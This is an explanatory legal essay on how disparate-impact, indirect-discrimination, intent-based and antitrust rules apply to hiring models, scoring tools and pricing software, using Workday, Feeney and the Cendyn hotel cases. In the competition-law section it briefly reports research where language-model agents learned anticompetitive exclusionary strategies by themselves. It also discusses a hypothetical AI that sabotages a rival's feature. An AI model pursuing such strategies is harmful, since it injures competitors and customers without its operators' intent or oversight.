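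Workday also argued that Mobley had not identified one specific practice, since its tools adapt to each employer's preferences, but Lin thought the breadth of his rejections made it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component. This was weak evidence compared with the worked example, because Mobley had no figures on who got the jobs and therefore no comparison group. It was enough because a court at that stage assumes that the alleged facts are true.

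In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) greatly expanded the case. It allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim if they had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, but its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation and told the two sides to work out which results would qualify.

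Her answer on which practice to test matters for any vendor. She treated the AI recommendation system as one policy, even though employers could switch it off or ignore it and its effects might vary between them. Claimants could try to use statistics to prove its net effect across all employers. Applicants could seek an order stopping the practice even if they weren't qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

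Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not accept the group's size as a reason to withhold notice. But the standard at this stage was low, and Workday can ask her to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence.

In July 2025 the judge extended the group to applicants screened with AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) set out a plan for an administrator to check would-be members against a list of employers that had used Workday's AI features. Two law firms representing the applicants were accepting members until March 7, 2026, according to Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*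 (2026).

The age claim rests on unsettled law. On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants, but the trade site HR Dive reports that Lin found the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the other way. The whole age group's claim depends on this point, so Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* understates the March order's importance by summing it up as "not much, carry on". In July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately.

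Age law also gives employers an easier defence. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can justify a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful method was available. The second model in the worked example would therefore help a 55-year-old suing over age much less than it would help a woman suing over sex.

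### Getting the numbers out of Workday

An effects test depends on data, and the applicants have had trouble getting it. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, she accepted that Workday's lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. She also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias.

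Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. She ordered Workday to produce the demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, she also pointed out that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

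These rulings weaken one of the main practical arguments for effects-based rules, because a claimant can count outcomes only if she can get the records. Maatman et al. advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing, which would make the most useful evidence of a disparity the hardest to obtain. A company that wants to rely on its tests in court will probably have to disclose them, so the privilege mainly protects results that look bad.

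The June 22, 2026 ruling went mostly against Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin applied California's anti-discrimination law to the company because it allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The law applied even though applicants lived and applied elsewhere, and Workday's liability did not depend on first proving its customers liable.

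Lin also let one applicant, Jill Hughes, pursue a claim that the software screened people out through proxies for illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. HR Dive reports that the claim concerned asthma and cancer survivorship. Lin rejected a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

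None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. Workday calls the claims false. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the company's statement that its technology considers only job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. Considering only job qualifications wouldn't defeat an effects-based claim, but leaving the hiring decisions to employers could matter a great deal if the evidence shows that they mostly ignored the scores. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported Mobley in 2024, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a presidential order in April 2025 directed it to stop using the disparate impact theory.

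### Two settlements over scores

Other effects-based cases have ended in settlements. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in 2021. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. She and other applicants alleged that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but did not account for the voucher, which guaranteed much of the rent. They argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

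SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside organisation had validated the score. The voucher argument shows how a claimant can challenge the justification for a model without examining its inner workings. If a score is meant to predict unpaid rent, she can ask why it leaves out the voucher money that will go toward the rent.

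In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI underwriting. Her office alleged that one of Earnest's models had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to test its models and keep written rules for their use.

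The college default rate is a clear example of a proxy. It may help predict repayment, but a lender that uses it judges each graduate by whether other people repaid their loans. The complaint about testing is different because it faults Earnest for failing to test its model as well as for the gap. Neither settlement produced a court ruling on the models, so they show what companies will agree to rather than what the law requires.

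### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

European Union law and Britain's Equality Act 2010 call the equivalent wrong indirect discrimination. A claimant must show that an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then prove that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives similarly require the means to be "appropriate and necessary". Neither has a four-fifths guideline, though a gap between rates of 30 and 20 percent would be useful evidence.

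Proportionality combines the justification and the search for alternatives into one question, and the employer bears the burden of proof on both. In the worked example, a British tribunal could ask the firm why it needed the current model when the second one did the job equally well. A firm that had never looked for alternatives would struggle to answer. This rule seems to suit learned models better than the American one, because it places the burden on a party that can obtain the training data or choose another supplier.

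Courts applying these laws have also dealt with unexplained gaps. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass before they could be promoted. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40 percent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused their disadvantage, but didn't have to explain the gap. Lady Hale added that there is no shame in having to justify a practice, since there may be good reasons for it.

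In a 1989 case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss, the European Court of Justice held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system is wholly opaque and women on average earn less across a fairly large group of employees. This reasoning also closely fits a black-box model.

Court rulings on algorithms themselves are still rare. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo over a program that ranked riders for access to shifts. The program lowered a rider's ranking for missing a booked shift, whatever the reason, so it treated a rider on strike like one who had simply not turned up. The court found indirect discrimination and ordered the company to pay trade unions €50,000. Because the rule was simple, the case offers little guidance on how a court would assess necessity for a model too complex to summarise.

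### Do effects tests lead to quotas?

Critics have long argued that employers who must justify every gap will avoid gaps by hiring to meet a numerical target. Models make this easier. A developer can train a model to keep the ratio of selection rates above 0.8 without checking whether it measures the right thing. The current model in the example would reach 0.8 by passing eight more women.

The majority in *Inclusive Communities* set limits to contain the danger. A claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant can point to a policy that caused it. Judges should examine that causal link early and dismiss weak cases promptly. Defendants must be able to explain the valid interests their policies serve, because the law targets only barriers that are "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary". When a claimant wins, the court should concentrate on removing the offending practice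 by race-neutral means, because racial targets or quotas could raise constitutional problems.

Employment law also limits how the firm can correct a disparity. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the firm couldn't lower the pass mark for women. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam after seeing that too few Black firefighters had done well. The Court distinguished this from designing a fair test before anyone takes it. A firm therefore takes less legal risk if it compares models before deployment than if it throws out results afterwards, though how far it may use data on race or sex to choose between models is still disputed.

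These limits answer much of the objection. The firm in the example could keep a ratio of 0.67 if its model predicted performance and nobody could find a better one. If it adopted the second model, women would still pass less often than men, and no rule would set the number of women it had to select. The objection is stronger for firms that settle or adjust their numbers because a trial costs too much, since they never benefit from the defences.

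The same limits make it harder to bring good claims. After *Inclusive Communities* returned to the trial court, the non-profit lost in 2016 because it had pointed to the state's general use of discretion without isolating a specific policy that caused the pattern. Applicants facing an opaque model could lose for the same reason if a court requires them to identify which part of the model caused the gap.

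## What can a test of discriminatory intent catch when a model makes the decision?

Under an intent test, a court examines why a firm chose or kept its model. American courts defined discriminatory intent mainly in constitutional cases about government bodies, and they use similar ideas in disparate treatment claims against private employers.

### The rule in Washington v. Davis

Around 1970, applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a test of vocabulary and reading that federal agencies used widely. Black applicants failed it at about four times the rate of white applicants. The scores predicted results in the police training course, but nobody had shown that they predicted job performance.

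Two rejected Black applicants argued that the test was unconstitutional. A court of appeals borrowed the effects standard from *Griggs* and agreed. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that unequal results do not make an official act unconstitutional unless it has a discriminatory purpose. The applicants had not alleged such a purpose, and the department's recruiting was evidence against one. It had actively sought Black recruits, who made up 44 percent of its intake after August 1969.

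The Court worried about how far a constitutional effects rule would reach. Such a rule might have required judges to strike down many taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements, because these burden poor people, and therefore the average Black person, more than wealthier white people. Legislators could adopt an effects rule for a particular field, as Congress had for employment, but the Court would not impose one on everything a government does.

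Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the line between purpose and effect was less clear than the majority implied. He reasoned that the best evidence of intent is often what happened, and that if a disparity is extreme enough, it hardly matters whether a court calls its test one of purpose or effect. One of his examples was an 1886 case in which San Francisco officials refused laundry permits to Chinese owners but granted them to almost everyone else.

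### "Because of" or "in spite of"

Three years later, the Court had to decide what counts as a discriminatory purpose when lawmakers know whom a law will disadvantage. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score in a 1971 exam for a job with Massachusetts's Board of Dental Examiners. State law placed all veterans who passed the exam above all non-veterans, so she ranked sixth, behind five men, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, largely because women had never been subject to the draft.

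In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the legislature must have foreseen that its preference for veterans would harm women, but ruled against Feeney by seven votes to two. It held that discriminatory purpose means a decision-maker "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans, its definition of a veteran had always been open to women, and the preference also disadvantaged nearly 1.9 million men.

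Foresight is still evidence of intent. The Court wrote in a footnote in *Feeney* that when harm to a group is as inevitable as it was in that case, a judge can reasonably draw "a strong inference" that the decision-maker wanted it. The inference failed in *Feeney* because the state's aim was legitimate and the law's history contradicted any wish to cause the harm.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would have made the state prove that sex had played no part in its choice. Most states gave veterans a few extra points on the exam, which helped them without excluding women. Massachusetts had long exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, and Marshall took this as a sign that legislators understood how the preference affected women in all other jobs.

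### Reading purpose from circumstances

The standard list of circumstances from which American courts infer a discriminatory purpose comes from a dispute over a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated low-cost housing. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider:

- how much more heavily the decision falls on one group
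- its historical background
- the events that led up to it
- departures from the usual procedure or criteria
- what the decision-makers said at the time.

A claimant must show that discrimination was a motivating factor, but not that it was the only or main purpose. The village of Arlington Heights won because the evidence beyond the disparity was weak. It had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 and had handled the rezoning request in the usual way. The Court said the case would have been far different if the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of the housing plan.

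A model's history can supply the same kinds of evidence. Version records show when someone added an input and what had happened shortly before. A firm departs from its usual procedure if it skips the validation it does for its other models, and from its usual criteria if it accepts lower accuracy than it normally would. Messages between the people who built and bought the model may reveal what they wanted.

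### Four firms with the same gap

Suppose four firms each use a model that passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. Under an effects test, all four would have to justify their models, while an intent test would treat them differently depending on how the gap arose. The last column of the table covers direct discrimination, which is the British counterpart of disparate treatment and doesn't require a hostile motive.

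| What the firm did | American intent test | British direct discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model each applicant's sex, and the model marked women down | Liable | Liable |
| Chose employment gaps as an input in order to exclude women | Liable, if the claimant can prove the reason | Liable, if the claimant can prove the reason |
| Trained the model on past decisions, from which it learned a proxy for sex | Not liable | Disputed; depends on how closely the proxy matches sex |
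| Audited the model, saw the gap and carried on | Disputed, but knowledge alone is not enough | Depends on what the model uses, not on what the firm knew |

A firm that uses sex as a model input is liable even if it only wanted accurate predictions. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII although the generalisation was true, because the statute protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Court held that an openly sex-based rule is disparate treatment even without malice, so "intent" here means deliberately using the trait.

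This claim can be easier to prove against a model than against a person. An expert can change "female" to "male" in a rejected application, leave everything else alone and see whether the score rises. The law is less clear if a firm uses sex to make the model fairer, for instance by having it treat employment gaps differently for women and men. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, think British law may allow this if nobody is treated less favourably as a result, but they found no legal guidance on it.

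A firm that chooses a proxy in order to exclude women commits what American lawyers originally called "proxy discrimination". *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of redlining, in which companies denied services to neighbourhoods because of the race of the people who lived there. The law clearly covers such conduct, but a model can hide it. A manager who wants fewer women could train fifty models of similar accuracy and keep the one that rejects the most women, and every input would still have a plausible business reason. Barocas and Selbst called this masking. The claimant's best evidence may be that the firm departed from its usual practice. If it chose all its other models for accuracy but this one ranked fourth, a judge can ask the firm to explain the choice.

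### A proxy that nobody chose

*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* describes an Amazon recruiting tool that penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it also marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon abandoned the tool. Training had found a pattern that matched past outcomes, and there is no sign that anyone at Amazon chose that pattern because it hurt women, so an American intent test would miss it. The test would also miss proxies for illness like those Jill Hughes alleges in the Workday case, if the software had learned them unaided.

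Using a proxy that is useful only because it reveals a trait is a form of disparate impact, according to the American scholars Prince and Schwarcz, although a model that does so might seem to act "because of" that trait. Weerts and colleagues discuss their example of an insurer that predicts health costs from membership of a patient support group, which is informative only because it reveals that someone carries the gene for Huntington's disease. Showing that a model relies on such a proxy therefore gives a claimant little help where no effects test is available, as in constitutional cases and, since 2026, under the federal lending regulation.

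British law may catch more of these cases. Eastleigh council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, use its swimming pool free. Peter James had to pay while his wife got in free, though both were 61. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords ruled that this was direct discrimination. The council's motive of helping retired people was irrelevant because James would have got in free if he had been a woman. Direct discrimination usually has no justification defence, so the council couldn't defend the policy by showing it had a good reason for it.

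Pension age perfectly separated 61-year-old men from 61-year-old women, although it was not itself sex. Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that deleting a protected trait from a model's inputs does not protect a British firm if the model still uses an exact proxy for it. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that some learned bias is direct discrimination, and criticise the common view that lawyers should treat it mainly as indirect.

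According to Weerts and colleagues, a claimant must show first that some feature or combination of features is inextricably linked to a protected trait, and second that the model uses it in a way that significantly worsens her result. The combination may not be obvious. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year. Having attended the school is weak evidence of a person's sex, but the former students above a certain age may all be men.

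British courts generally require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected trait. A penalty for attending a women's college would probably meet that test, but a penalty for employment gaps would not, since men have them too. The EU's Court of Justice has been more flexible. It said that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also apply to a large political badge.

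Many learned proxies probably fall between these examples. Suppose a combination of sports, vocabulary and career dates singles out 200 résumés, of which 190 come from women. Under the British test, a claim of direct discrimination would fail because the other ten come from men. That seems odd, because a manager who guessed applicants' sex from their first names and got ten wrong would still be discriminating directly. But the manager would be acting on a belief about each applicant's sex, whereas the model may be responding to something that women merely do more often.

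Unconscious bias is another possible basis for a claim. Kelly-Lyth (2023) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that British workers can claim direct discrimination when a manager's implicit bias affects a decision about them. Weerts and colleagues do not, for now, extend this to a model trained on that manager's decisions, because judges have handled such cases intuitively and have left no test that anyone could apply to a machine.

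Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a narrower definition, under which discrimination is direct only if the decision-maker treats someone badly and regards that person's protected trait as a reason for doing so. A firm that doesn't know what its model has learned would then rarely discriminate directly. This definition is hard to reconcile with *James*, where the council was thinking about pensions rather than sex. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers it arguable that a perfect proxy found by an algorithm amounts to direct discrimination, but knows of no court that has tested the point.

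### Seeing the gap and carrying on

The hardest case is a firm that audits its model. Suppose its data scientist reports that the model passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and the managers discuss the report and keep the model. Nobody wanted the gap when the firm bought the model, but the managers now know that it will keep rejecting a larger share of women than of men.

*Feeney* seems to protect a firm that knows its model produces a gap between groups but keeps using it because it identifies good employees. The Massachusetts legislature knew that its hiring preference for veterans disadvantaged women and kept renewing it, but the Supreme Court found no discriminatory intent because the legislature had acted in spite of that effect, not because of it. Judge Lin applied the same distinction in *Mobley v. Workday* when she held that awareness of adverse consequences is not intent.

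The *Feeney* test covers decisions to reaffirm a policy as well as decisions to adopt one. This matters for learned models because training a model may involve no decision about women, but managers make one when they meet to discuss an audit of its effects on women. A court can examine what the managers read, what they said and whether they followed their usual procedure.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the managers learned from the audit. If they learned only that there was a gap, and the firm can show that the model predicts performance, the inference of discriminatory purpose is weak. If they also learned that the model was marking down the word "women's", they knew it was penalising something very close to sex. By keeping the model, they arguably adopted that criterion as their own, which puts them in nearly the same position as the firm that used sex as an input.

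The evidence is stronger still if the audit presented managers with a second model that predicted performance equally well, passed 25 percent of the women and cost no more to run. Managers who say they accepted the gap "in spite of" its effect on women have to explain what they gained by accepting it. If they gained nothing, a judge may reasonably suspect that the gap was part of the reason they chose the first model. Massachusetts had a better explanation in *Feeney*, because a weaker preference would have helped veterans less.

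The firm might still have an innocent explanation. Its managers may have put off acting, or may not have recognized how an unfamiliar model was failing. Their lawyers may have warned them that changing a selection method in response to results by sex could itself be unlawful, given the ruling against New Haven in *Ricci*. If the judge believed any of these explanations, the claim would fail, because it requires a purpose to exclude women and indifference to them is not enough.

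Some would go further and treat knowledge as intent, as tort law does. American courts already do something similar under the federal law against sex discrimination in education. A school that knows one pupil is sexually harassing another and responds with deliberate indifference can be liable for intentional discrimination, even if it never wanted the harassment. The school is tolerating someone else's discrimination, so the comparison helps most when an audit has found that a model uses a proxy for sex. A gap in outcomes alone might come from a fair measure of the job, and until someone checks, nobody knows whether there is any discrimination to tolerate.

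Treating knowledge of a disparity as intent would also leave little of the intent test. Any large employer that keeps statistics knows of some disparity, just as legislators know that a sales tax falls hardest on the poor. The rule would bring back much of the effects-based liability that the Court rejected in *Davis*, and it would give firms a reason not to audit.

A version of Marshall's approach would fit this firm's case better. If the claimant proved that the managers knew of a large gap and had a comparable model available, the firm would have to show why it kept the old one, and a genuine reason would be enough. But the majority in *Feeney* did not adopt Marshall's approach, and the claimant would also need to see the audit. The privilege ruling in Workday's case shows how hard that can be.

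In Britain, the audit matters mainly for indirect discrimination because, as Kelly-Lyth argues, an employer should switch to a less biased, equally accurate system if it can reasonably obtain one.

### The case for asking about intent

Those who favour intent tests believe the law owes each person the same treatment. In *Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a Black applicant who failed Test 21 had no better constitutional claim than a white applicant who failed it, because both took the same test. In *Feeney*, it wrote that the Constitution guarantees "equal laws, not equal results". On this view, a hiring model that gives the same low score to a man and a woman with the same employment gap has treated them equally.

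Defenders of an intent test also rely on statutory wording. Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Defenders take "because of" to mean the employer's reason, and "individual" to rule out claims based on group averages. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar argument about "because of" in his dissent in *Inclusive Communities*, the housing case. The argument is weaker for Title VII, because Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991. It is stronger for the housing and age laws, where the courts inferred an effects test from more general wording.

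The most serious objection to disparate impact rules is that correcting a gap between groups is itself discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that these rules put a "racial thumb on the scales" because they push employers to look at results by race and act on them. In the last section's example, switching to the second model would let through ten more women and four fewer men. Critics would say those four men lost their interviews because of their sex.

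That objection is strong if the firm adjusts the scores until the numbers look right. It is weaker if the firm chooses between two equally accurate models, because the four men had no prior right to the first one. If the firm had found the second model first, nobody would think it had taken anything from them.

The other reply is that a model can apply one rule to everyone and still reproduce old exclusions. Kelly-Lyth imagines a hiring model that favours people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because managers who may have been biased promoted such people.

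The law that already forbids managers to discriminate doesn't help a woman who applies now, even if, as defenders of intent tests can argue, the managers are the ones at fault. The managers whose decisions trained the model never saw her application, and the people who run the model may never have made a decision about women.

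## How does competition law treat prices raised through algorithms?

A customer who has overpaid usually has to satisfy an intent standard and then an effects standard, whereas a woman rejected by a hiring model can often bring a claim under either or both. An American court first asks whether rival firms agreed, which comes close to asking about their state of mind. For most kinds of agreement, it then asks how the agreement affected the market. If two pricing systems separately learn to keep prices high, customers may be able to prove the harm and still lose because they can't prove an agreement.

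### The agreement comes first

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute from 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit described an agreement in the usual terms, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A claimant therefore has to prove a shared plan, which makes this first step an intent-based standard.

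Courts can infer the plan from the firms' conduct. Similar prices alone are not enough, because each firm may have reacted to the same costs or watched the others' prices. The claimant must also show "plus factors," of which the Third Circuit lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances exchanged at a meeting.

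Courts then judge most agreements under the rule of reason, whose steps the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The claimant must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or reducing output. The defendant then offers a justification, and the claimant can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. A disparate impact case has nearly the same structure, including the search for a less harmful alternative.

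Courts, however, treat agreements between rivals to fix prices as illegal "per se". In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the other recent appeal over hotel software, Bea (2025) explains that a claimant who has proved such an agreement needn't show its effect on the market or what the parties intended by it. A cartel therefore breaks the law even if it never manages to raise prices. This rule spares courts a long economic trial over conduct that almost always does harm, but it makes the case depend almost entirely on proving the agreement.

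Price-fixing can also be a crime. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court required proof of intent for a criminal antitrust conviction, but it accepted knowledge of the probable consequences as enough.

### Object, effect and awareness in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition by "object or effect". Price-fixing restricts competition by object, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that prices rose. If an agreement doesn't restrict competition by object, the Commission must prove its effects on competition. EU courts determine an agreement's object from its terms, aims and context. They may consider what the parties intended, but they don't have to find any particular intention.

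Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to software in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message through the system announcing a 3 percent cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. Sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency had read it.

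The same court has extended liability slightly beyond actual knowledge. In *VM Remonts* (2016), an outside consultant helped several firms bid for a contract to supply food to schools, and used one firm's prices to set the others'. The Court said a firm could be liable for the consultant's conduct if it could reasonably have foreseen that conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. This test combines an objective standard of conduct with something like recklessness.

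A pricing-software vendor is in much the same position as that consultant. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), similarly advises firms that they may be breaking the law if they can reasonably expect that a recommended price draws on a rival's confidential data, even if nobody has told them so. A deployer therefore takes a legal risk if it never asks where its recommended prices come from.

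### A dominant firm needs no accomplice

The rules for a single powerful firm don't require an agreement, and in American law they depend mainly on effects. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered how Microsoft had protected Windows from Netscape's web browser, which might have let developers write programs that ran on any operating system. The government had to show that each practice harmed competition. Microsoft could then offer a justification, and the government could rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. The court said it focused on the effect of the conduct, not the intent behind it, and that evidence of intent mattered only for understanding the likely effect.

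Internal documents still mattered under this test, because a firm's own forecast is good evidence of what its conduct was likely to do. The court cited some of Microsoft's to confirm that the company had meant to mislead developers who used the Java programming language and had predicted the effect. American law also still requires a specific intent to monopolise for the related offence of attempted monopolisation.

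The *Microsoft* test works well for Bathaee's hypothetical AI that removes a slow feature a rival depends on. A court would ask whether the removal harmed competition and, if so, whether the product became faster. An engineer can measure the change in speed without knowing why the AI removed the feature. The CMA cites research from 2025 in which agents built on language models learned harmful exclusionary strategies by themselves, so a real case may arise soon.

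European law has moved towards an effects-based standard and then part of the way back. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, largely over rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of certain chips from it. A lower EU court upheld the fine in 2014 because it considered such rebates unlawful by their nature. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Intel v Commission* (2017), holding that if a dominant firm produces evidence that its conduct could not have shut out competitors, the Commission must examine factors such as how much of the market the rebates covered, how long they lasted and how large they were. The Commission must also consider whether the firm had a strategy to exclude equally efficient rivals, which reintroduces a small element of intent. The lower court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024.

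The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on September 3, set out its current approach to dominant firms that exclude competitors. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), practices such as exclusive dealing are now presumed harmful unless the dominant firm rebuts the presumption. Paul, Weiss' *The EU's New Roadmap for Exclusionary Abuses* describes a move away from lengthy effects-based assessments. Firms can still defend their conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary or produced efficiencies that benefit consumers and outweigh the harm, according to the European Commission's *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026).

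Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, fairly objects that the Commission keeps considerable room to decide when vigorous competition has become unlawful exclusion, which leaves firms less certain of the law. But the presumptions only change who must produce evidence about effects, and do not introduce an intent test. The Guidelines don't bind the EU courts, which can still require the analysis they required in *Intel*.

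Competition law offers customers little protection against high prices alone. American law generally lets a firm charge whatever it likes if it gained its monopoly lawfully. EU law forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair prices, and it can treat several firms as jointly dominant, but regulators have seldom used these rules against rivals whose prices rose in parallel.

### The same hotel software in two appeals

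Software that only carries out an agreement between people raises no new legal problem. The CMA gives the example of a case it decided in 2016, in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the deal. The American hotel cases are harder because the guests who sued could not point to a conversation in which the hotels made such an agreement.

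Cendyn licenses a program called GuestRev to hotels. Each hotel continuously sends the program its current prices and occupancy. The program recommends room rates at least once a day and can load them directly into the hotel's booking system. Guests of casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate cases, and both trial courts dismissed them before the guests could gather evidence from the defendants.

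| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, raised prices | The hotels agreed with one another to follow Cendyn's rates |
| Rivals' confidential data | The guests did not allege that Cendyn pooled or shared it | The guests alleged that Cendyn combined it to recommend each hotel's rates |
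| 90 percent acceptance rate | The guests cited Cendyn's marketing | The guests said it applied to the hotels they were suing |
| Overriding a rate | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did it |
| Hotels began using the software | From 2004 to about 2014 | From 2004 to 2018 |
| Outcome | The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on August 15, 2025 | The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 29, 2026 |

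The Las Vegas guests had first alleged an agreement among the hotels but dropped that claim on appeal. Bea therefore assumed that each hotel had chosen the software independently. He compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a late check-out, but they would still have an incentive to compete. The licences did not limit what any hotel could charge, so he found no restraint on the market for rooms and did not apply the rule of reason. In a footnote he added that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others.

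The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues that the panel confused a restraint with its effects. It says that every agreement restrains trade, so the court should have asked whether the licences raised prices and reduced occupancy, as the guests had alleged. This argument has some merit, because the rule of reason exists to weigh such effects. But Bea also had a practical worry that if a shared supplier and a later price rise were enough to support a claim, a hotel might have to defend its room rates in court after hiring the same painter as its neighbour.

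Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the guests asked the Supreme Court whether agreements between a pricing vendor and competing firms are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. The Court refused to hear the case on April 20, 2026, which doesn't mean it agreed with the lower court's ruling.

The Atlantic City guests continued to claim that there was an agreement and supported the claim with figures. They alleged that the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more per room, which would raise room revenue by about 19 percent. General inflation probably explains a good part of the revenue increase from 2019 to 2022 but little of the increase from 2017 to 2019.

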